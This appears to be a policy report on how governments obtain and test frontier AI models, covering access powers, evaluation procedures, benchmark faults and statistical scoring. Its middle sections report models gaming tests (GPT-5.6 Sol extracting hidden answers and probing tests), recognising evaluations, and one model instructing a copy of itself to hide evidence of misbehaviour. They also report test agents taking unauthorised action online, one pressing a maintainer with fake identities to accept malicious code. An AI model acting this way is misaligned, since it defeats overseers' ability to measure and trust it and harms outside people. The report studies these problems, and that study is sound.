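Britain's arrangements are voluntary too. UK AISI says that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and to unreleased models. Narayan, the AI minister, claims in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* that Britain is the only country outside the United States that can test almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He also says that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

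The White House interrupted this access in September 2026 by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. American officials wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them, according to the Politico report summarised in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The interruption was short, but Britain had no law it could have used to end it.

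A report by a committee of MPs, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee would give the legal powers to a new regulator, which could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. UK AISI would remain a source of technical evidence. This division seems sensible because a developer may be more open with scientists who cannot punish it, but the testers would have to ask the regulator to act when a company refuses them access.

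The proposals already before Parliament do less, or have uncertain prospects:

- Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.
- The government plans its own amendments to that bill, on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. These would tell officials what had gone wrong but would not obviously open a model to them.
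- A private member's bill would ban superintelligent AI and monitor the resources needed to build it. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September, Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected it to make little progress without government support.

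### The European power to demand a model

The European Commission can compel access to general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act. Its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is meeting its obligations, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can trigger an investigation of systemic risks. Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may then request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

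The implementing regulation of July 2026 specifies what this power covers. A request can cover model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can extend to the same access the company's own employees have, if that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds. Without them, a company could comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

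These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies offering access, as Britain does. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without yet discussing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said at the time that access would become mandatory in August where necessary.

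The Commission first used its new powers to request information rather than models. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in such matters, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered security, independent evaluations, monitoring after release, copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the Office can conduct its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. The answers could be useful to testers, but they are the companies' accounts of themselves.

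### When a developer refuses

In the United States and Britain, a testing body that a developer turns away can appeal to ministers or wait and test the public version. Either way, it loses the weeks in which a warning would have been most useful. Its measurements also lack a data point. If the missing model is the strongest one, the body will underestimate the frontier and may mistake its loss of access for a slowdown in progress.

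The EU can fine a company, but not quickly, because the Commission must first send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, when there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the European market. A developer might worry more about losing customers than about a fine that arrives months later.

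The US government could still block the Commission from using this power to get a model, and the AI Act cannot prevent that. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If it did so again while the Commission was demanding access, the company would have to break either US or EU rules. European lawyers could establish that a fine was due, but the AI Office would still not have the model.

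So far the voluntary agreements have produced far more testing than the Commission's powers, which took effect only in August 2026. CAISI and UK AISI have each examined dozens of systems, often with safeguards off. A hostile developer would be unlikely to help as much with the technical details. Still, the September interruption is a good reason to have a legal power in reserve. A government with that power can rely on cooperation for most tests and use the power only for the few that a developer would rather avoid.

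### One CAISI run, step by step

An agency with access to a model still has to set it up for testing, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released this open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and installed them on its own cloud servers rather than using an interface run by Z.ai or another company. The assessment warns that tests run through those interfaces might give different results, especially on safeguards.

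CAISI then had to choose between the full version of GLM-5.2, which stores each number in 16 bits, and a compressed version, which uses eight bits and needs less memory. Compression can make a model slightly worse, but CAISI chose the compressed version because Z.ai appears to use it for its own customers. It also adopted Z.ai's recommended settings, including maximum thinking.

As with DeepSeek V4, CAISI checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developer's published scores on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics benchmark AIME 2026. The match also suggested that compression had done little damage. However, the check could not show whether test answers had leaked into the model's training data, because CAISI would have reproduced the inflated scores too.

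For tasks that require many steps, CAISI fixed the scaffold and the budget. It used the standard agent in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and limited how much text a model could read and write. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. CAISI counts them by a weighted formula:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

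The low weight on total input makes sense because an agent usually rereads its whole record at each step. Suppose it writes 200,000 tokens, receives 400,000 tokens of new material and takes in 10 million tokens in total, including rereading. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 492,000, just within the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified. The limit is a million for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. NIST gives the same limits for the DeepSeek V4 evaluation in April, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. A common budget still favours models that work concisely, and a larger one might help a model that needs longer to reach the answer.

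ExploitBench needed different treatment. CAISI adjusted its scaffold to match the benchmark's public version closely and allowed each model 300 messages per task.

CAISI accessed the American models in the comparison (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) through their developers' systems or similar cloud services. It disabled system-level safeguards on these models for the capability tests. Otherwise, blocked requests would have counted as failures, and the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, would have looked closer to the American ones than it was. CAISI left model-level safeguards in place on every model, so the scores may understate what GLM-5.2 could do for an attacker who removed its refusals. For the separate tests of safeguards, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them.

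Small choices in this procedure affected the results. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. On one of those tests, OTIS-AIME 2025, all five models compared scored between 97 and 100 percent, so changing the prompt could easily have shifted a score by more than the gap between models.

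The form of a request mattered even more for safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to develop a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have told ministers that the safeguards were fairly good.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

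The way a test is scored can change the result after the model has finished. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass.

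METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below the 50 percent threshold, so the rule for counting cheating decides whether the task falls within the model's time horizon.

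None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly without the shortcut, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task METR tested.

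The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would mean it could do almost seven weeks of a person's work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but a government that reached it the same way would again be depending on developers' figures, and an independent test was supposed to reduce that dependence.

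METR handled the problem well by publishing all three readings. A public agency should do the same, and should choose its main rule before it sees the results, as CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4. It should take equal care with the wording of instructions, because METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact phrasing of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Models that recognise a test

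Besides cheating, *evaluation awareness* can make test results misleading. This means that a model recognises that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as invented companies, unusually tidy instructions or a program that marks the answers. If a model behaves differently when it notices them, its results won't show how it behaves with customers. It might be more careful than usual to refuse harmful requests, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. It might also hold back on a dangerous task and look less capable than it is, or find ways to satisfy the marking program and look more capable.

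The evidence that models notice tests is stronger than the evidence about how much this distorts scores. UK AISI found no deliberate underperformance in the transcripts it searched for its 2025 report. In 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not estimate the effect on the results. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

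METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Research by UK AISI also suggests that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's account of British regulation. METR argues that a conventional test before release cannot show whether a model is well behaved or has learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is probably the best argument for embedded evaluation, although evaluators inside the company might still be unable to tell the two kinds of model apart.

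An agency must also protect people outside its tests, particularly when it turns safeguards off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 cyber test runs in July 2026, and one agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. UK AISI had allowed internet access without monitoring the runs as they happened. It found no resulting harm and is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

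## Building tests that stay valid

An agency with good access to a model still needs sound tests to run on it. A benchmark can contain errors from the start, and contamination and saturation make even a good one less useful over time. Whoever builds a benchmark has to choose a capability, write tasks, find out how well people do on them, mark the answers, keep questions secret, run the test, renew it and eventually retire it, and things can go wrong at every step.

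### Choosing a capability and writing the tasks

A benchmark can fail because its builders choose the wrong subject. Developers' commercial interests are one cause. In the IFP essay *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang add that academics favour specialised tasks they can publish, which leaves few tests for public problems such as power grid resilience. Governments also overlook subjects. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks for testing in fields such as healthcare, agriculture and transport, but Jensen and Atalan point out in CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* that the plan's list omits foreign policy, where officials might use models to weigh diplomatic and economic responses to China.

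NIST has drafted a framework, TEVV-Athlon, that could help agencies choose. It has four stages for building a test around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The cheapest tasks come from work that people have already done. SWE-bench, the original version of SWE-bench Verified, took its problems from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the programmers' fixes and tests. These tasks are realistic, but the programmers were writing for colleagues and often settled details in long exchanges that a model doesn't see. The fixes are also public, so a model may have trained on them. Epoch AI avoided this problem with FrontierMath by asking mathematicians to write original problems. These cost more and still turned out to contain many errors.

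One inexpensive check is to try the questions on people. The Diamond subset of GPQA, a science benchmark, includes only questions that both experts who tried them answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter removes many ambiguous or overly easy questions.

### Measuring what people can do

Evaluators need human results to interpret a score, but these are expensive to collect for long tasks. METR's time-horizon suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which METR expects to take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing three people on a 16-hour task means paying for 48 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail the task.

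Estimates of how long a task takes also depend on how the times are averaged. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, the ordinary average is five hours, but the geometric mean, which METR uses, is four. Ordinary averages would make METR's time estimates about 25 percent longer. METR also excludes failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If it instead treated a failure after ten hours as evidence that the task takes more than ten, its estimates would be longer still. Both choices are reasonable, but an official who reads "four hours" should know that another competent tester might have reported five. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the method's main developers warned that many people overstate its precision.

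### Marking the answers

Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, but a mistake in the answer key affects every model on every run. OpenAI found many such mistakes when it audited two widely used coding benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

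The most common fault was tests that required details the task did not specify. One test rejected any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task. Other tests checked for features the task did not mention. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one.

About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore faulty, and a model that solved all the others would score around 84 percent. A higher score suggests that the model guessed or remembered what the tests required. CAISI measured 89.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026, although CAISI's scoring may give some credit for incomplete fixes.

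OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and engineers judged 249 broken, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks.

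FrontierMath did no better, although mathematics is easier to mark than software. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records Epoch AI's announcement in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of 50 problems were faulty. If every fault made the expected answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every Tier 4 problem correctly would have scored 62 percent. People had been quoting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half before these corrections.

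OpenAI had the staff to check the coding benchmarks and a reason to do so, since it uses the results in its own safety decisions. But it also created SWE-bench Verified and sells coding models. Because it audited problems that its own model had failed, it was bound to find mostly faults that lower scores and to miss those that raise scores by accepting bad solutions. The later audit looked at model attempts more widely, and the engineers found that 9.4 percent of tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. There is no sign that OpenAI slanted its findings, and it reported contamination in its own models. Still, a government would be unwise to depend on developers to identify broken tests.

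CAISI continued to use SWE-bench Verified in April and July, after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. An agency may have reasons to keep an old test, such as comparing new models with earlier ones, but someone in government has to weigh them against the test's known faults. The people who wrote the test are poorly placed to do this alone. CAISI and UK AISI, which already evaluate models together, could audit each other's private tests without revealing the questions to anyone outside government. This would take considerable work, since having five people review each of 286 tasks means 1,430 reviews.

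### Keeping questions secret and running the test

Public test questions end up in training data even when nobody intends to cheat. To check the extent of this in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the line numbers of the fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes naming a setting that the tests required but the task did not mention.

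A held-out test can still leak through the logs of the developer whose model it tests. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its restricted ARC-AGI-2 tasks "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, the benchmark's sponsor, which partly protects against OpenAI's models having an unfair advantage. Before the June correction, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the held-out problems and 25 percent of those OpenAI had. On the easier tiers, it solved 42 percent of the held-out problems and 52 percent of the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference was statistically significant. The results give no sign of an unfair advantage, but with only 20 held-out Tier 4 problems,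 each worth five percentage points, the comparison could detect only a large one.

Running the test can also introduce faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found several faults in the software it used to run the same benchmark and describes its repairs in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Even sound software can shift a result. When METR moved from its own testing software to UK AISI's Inspect, its estimate of o3's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, which is well within the margin of error but enough to change a ranking.

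### How fast tests wear out

Three difficult benchmarks lost most of their headroom within about a year or less:

| Test | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, late 2025); 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026); 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private tasks | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September, standard harness); 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, same day, provider adapter harness) |
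| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later |

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, the best model had solved about one problem in 20. The 13 percent in the table comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and represents six problems that can take experts weeks. Part of the later rise is due to the June correction, because models got no credit for right answers while the answer key was wrong, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

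ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Whether the test is saturated depends on the harness, the ARC Prize Foundation's word for a scaffold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the foundation published on 3 September, reports the model's scores with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company, and the foundation treats this score as the one to compare with other models. The provider adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers. An official who saw only one of the scores would misjudge how much further progress the test can measure.

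METR's suite also has a ceiling because it contains few tasks that the newest models cannot do, and METR needs tasks long enough for a model to fail in order to estimate its time horizon. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the time horizon was probably 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos, Palo Alto Networks warns* reports a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. Adding long tasks can narrow the margin. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

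Saturation rarely affects every question at once. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in such benchmarks were no longer informative, but a set of harder ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in those harder tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. An agency that retired a whole benchmark because its average score was high could therefore discard the questions it most needed.

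### Renewing and retiring a test

New questions keep a test useful but can make its results hard to compare over time. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because some tasks were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. Although the models had not changed, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the new suite better overall.

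METR published both sets of estimates, but it could re-test only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. An agency should therefore link each new edition of its test to the previous one, as statistical offices do, while the older models are still available. It should also keep its own copies of open-weight models for later comparisons.

In mathematics, Epoch AI has tried a different kind of renewal, with a new benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026 (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. An error in translating a problem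 into Lean could still make it invalid. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent.

A test this hard leaves room for years of progress, or possibly only months at the recent rate, but it cannot rank models that solve none of its problems. A problem also stops being useful once someone publishes a solution. Few subjects that matter to a ministry have an automatic checker like Lean, and no program can check whether a plan for a chemical attack would work.

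The usual mistake in retiring a benchmark is waiting too long. CAISI's July comparison still included three mathematics tests on which all five models scored at least 95 percent. But CAISI sensibly keeps results from retired benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to help place old and new models on the same scale.

### Four ways for a government to obtain tests

A government can build its own tests, commission them, hold other people's data and run the tests itself, or license a private set.

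CAISI built PortBench, which has models rewrite command-line tools. CAISI runs hidden test cases on each new version and records the percentage it passes, so partial success earns credit. The benchmark should also be easy to renew, because there are many tools and languages to combine. But the public has to take its quality on trust. In May 2026, NIST promised to provide a detailed description later.

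CTF-Archive-Diamond shows that a test the government builds need not be secret. CAISI assembled it from 285 difficult challenges on a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. In these "capture the flag" exercises, the solver breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. CAISI did not have to invent the challenges, and anyone can check them, but models may have trained on published solutions.

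DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, is the closest American example of a commissioned test. CAISI chose the subject, and Scale AI did much of the work under a joint research agreement. Federal agencies can contribute staff and equipment to such agreements but cannot pay the partner. DualChem was their first benchmark and came out 20 months after they announced the partnership. Experts selected its 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The best of about 30 models scored near 67 percent, so the test still has room to measure differences between better models.

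DualChem consists of ambiguous questions that a legitimate chemist might ask, not openly malicious requests. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop it found no such pattern.

A government should examine a contractor's ownership as carefully as the test questions. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025, four months after the partnership began, and hired Scale's chief executive. One of the companies the test should measure therefore has a large financial interest in the firm that holds DualChem's questions, though this does not mean Meta has seen them. A government should ask a contractor to disclose its owners and AI clients, and to report any change in either. It should also secure the right to run the test without the contractor and to replace the test's questions.

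Krier and Wang want the US government to commission many more tests through a small office that might be part of NIST. They budget $5 million per evaluation, including labour, infrastructure and prizes, and would count it a success if leading developers adopted the tests. Adoption would steer research towards neglected problems, as they intend, but it would also encourage developers to train for the tests. A government would therefore need a held-out version to measure whether the underlying ability had improved.

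NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to test models on data held for other organisations. An organisation supplies a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST tests the models in an isolated environment, so the developers never see the data. It protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US category for sensitive material that is not classified, and plans to publish each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty. According to NIST (2026), the programme began with three tests and results from one model, but should eventually cover hundreds of tasks.

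The initial tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* rightly warn against expecting similar performance on other tasks. The scheme could suit a hospital or tax office that cannot release its records but wants to know which model works on them. It is less useful for finding the most capable model in the world, because developers choose whether to take part. NIST would also need to stop companies from entering their own models in tests for which they supplied the data.

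Licensing an existing test is the quickest of the four options. CAISI used ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks in April without writing any of its own. However, it averaged the scores differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, so its figures do not match the official ranking. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include the test. An agency that licenses a test needs to agree beforehand how long it can use it and whether it may inspect every question.

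| Way to obtain a test | Secrecy | Cost | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build (PortBench, CTF-Archive) | The agency decides | High for original tasks, lower for public material | The agency judges its own work |
| Commission (DualChem) | The contractor also knows the questions | About $5 million each in Krier and Wang's plan | The contractor's owners and clients |
| Hold data (AI Technology Evaluation) | Strong, if the data are truly unpublished | Data owners supply the material, the agency pays to run it | A data owner may also have a model to promote |
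| License (ARC-AGI-2 semi-private) | Depends on who else has used the set | Probably lowest at first | The owner sets the terms and may have AI companies as sponsors |

The agency should own outright at least some of the tests it uses for a national estimate of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise it could lose them when a contractor changes hands or a licence ends. Commissioned and licensed tests are a reasonable way to cover more subjects. Comparing their results with those of the agency's own tests would help show whether either set is misleading.

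### Secret questions and public checking

Keeping a test secret helps prevent contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Faults in FrontierMath went uncorrected for a year and a half because very few people could read the problems. Anyone can check a public test such as SWE-bench Verified for errors, but its contents can end up in any model's training data. A classified cyber benchmark would be even harder to check than FrontierMath, since only people with security clearance could review it.

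Published samples help somewhat. Epoch AI has made 12 FrontierMath problems public. If 42 percent of a benchmark's problems contain errors, a random dozen would include about five bad ones, with roughly a one in 700 chance of including none. If only 5 percent contain errors, the dozen would more likely than not include none. A small sample can therefore reveal that a benchmark is very bad but cannot show that it is good. An outsider should choose the sample at random, because the benchmark's owner will be tempted to publish its best questions.

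A larger public part gives better evidence. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out ones and 276 private ones, according to Verdent, a software vendor. If the builders used the same process for all the tasks, reviewers can reasonably estimate the fault rate in the others from the public ones, and their suggested repairs will often apply to both. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones may have trained on the public ones.

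An agency can also rotate its questions. Suppose it has 400 and replaces 100 each year, publishing the old ones with their answers. After four years, outsiders can check the whole original set, and the 300 questions that carry over each year let the agency compare scores between editions. Outsiders will still find errors late, perhaps after a minister has relied on the score, and the agency has to pay for 100 new questions every year.

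Outside reviewers who promise confidentiality can find mistakes before the test is used. They should solve the problems themselves before seeing the official answers, since a plausible but wrong answer is easy to accept. AI can help find errors faster, as it did for FrontierMath, but an agency that pastes secret questions into a company's chatbot discloses them to that company. It would do better to run an open-weight model on its own servers.

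Software may eventually reduce the need to show anyone the questions. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for computing on data without revealing them (CAISI, 2026). The two organizations want to make it possible to test a model while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. That would protect questions from developers and model weights from the government, although someone would still have to read the questions to check whether the answers were right.

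## Turning test scores into an estimate of overall capability

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 gives 35 percentages for four AI models on nine benchmarks. An export official wants one figure for each model, and preferably a lag in months. Averaging each model's percentages gives a single figure but can rank the models in the wrong order.

### Why averages mislead

DeepSeek V4 equalled or beat OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI published both scores. Yet DeepSeek V4 averages 72.1 percent over its nine benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 mini averages 72.8 percent over its eight. DeepSeek V4's average is lower because it includes ARC-AGI-2, a harder benchmark on which it scored 46 percent. CAISI had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on that benchmark. Averaging only the shared benchmarks would avoid this problem, but agencies keep adding tests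 and retiring old ones, so models released two years apart may have almost none in common.

An average also treats equal percentage-point gains as equal improvements, even when they change the odds of success by very different amounts. The *odds* of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Improving from 50 to 60 percent raises a model's odds from 1 to 1.5, while improving from 89 to 99 percent raises them from about 8 to 99, or about twelvefold.

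The result also depends on how many tests each subject has. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 14 points in a plain average of the nine benchmarks, three of which are mathematics contests that both models get almost entirely right. If the official averages within each of the five subjects first, the lead grows to 20 points. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* says that average accuracy reveals little about where a model fails or how its abilities extend beyond the test.

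### The formula CAISI uses

CAISI borrows a method from educational testing, *item response theory* (IRT), which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. AI models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, which statisticians also call the Rasch model:

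p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

- p_ij is the probability that AI model i solves task j.
- θ_i (theta) is the ability of model i.
- δ_j (delta) is the difficulty of task j.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73 percent, and at three units above, it is 95 percent. The curve relating ability to the chance of success flattens at both ends, so a gain in ability changes the score a lot on tasks of medium difficulty and very little on tasks that are nearly impossible or very easy for the model.

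The formula implies that the odds of success are e^(θ_i − δ_j). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, leaving e^(θ_1 − θ_2). CAISI can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

To fit the formula, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that would make the record of which models solved which tasks most probable. It usually adjusts them in small steps until no change improves the fit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. A score of 800 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. CAISI's fit in May used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some that were not among the nine in the published comparison.

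If every AI model takes the same equally weighted tasks, the 1PL model ranks them exactly as their total scores do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. Compared with total scores, the 1PL model provides a more meaningful scale and can handle cases where some AI models haven't taken every test. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit statistical models also help evaluators quantify uncertainty, and that estimates of task difficulty can reveal how a benchmark works.

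CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. Without these weights, the subjects with the most tasks would dominate the result. On the nine published benchmarks alone, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond would each count for 20 percent, because each is the only test in its subject. The two software benchmarks and the two science benchmarks would count for 10 percent each, and the three mathematics contests for just under 7 percent each. A problem from the 30-question OTIS-AIME contest would count about three times as much as one of the 285 hacking puzzles.

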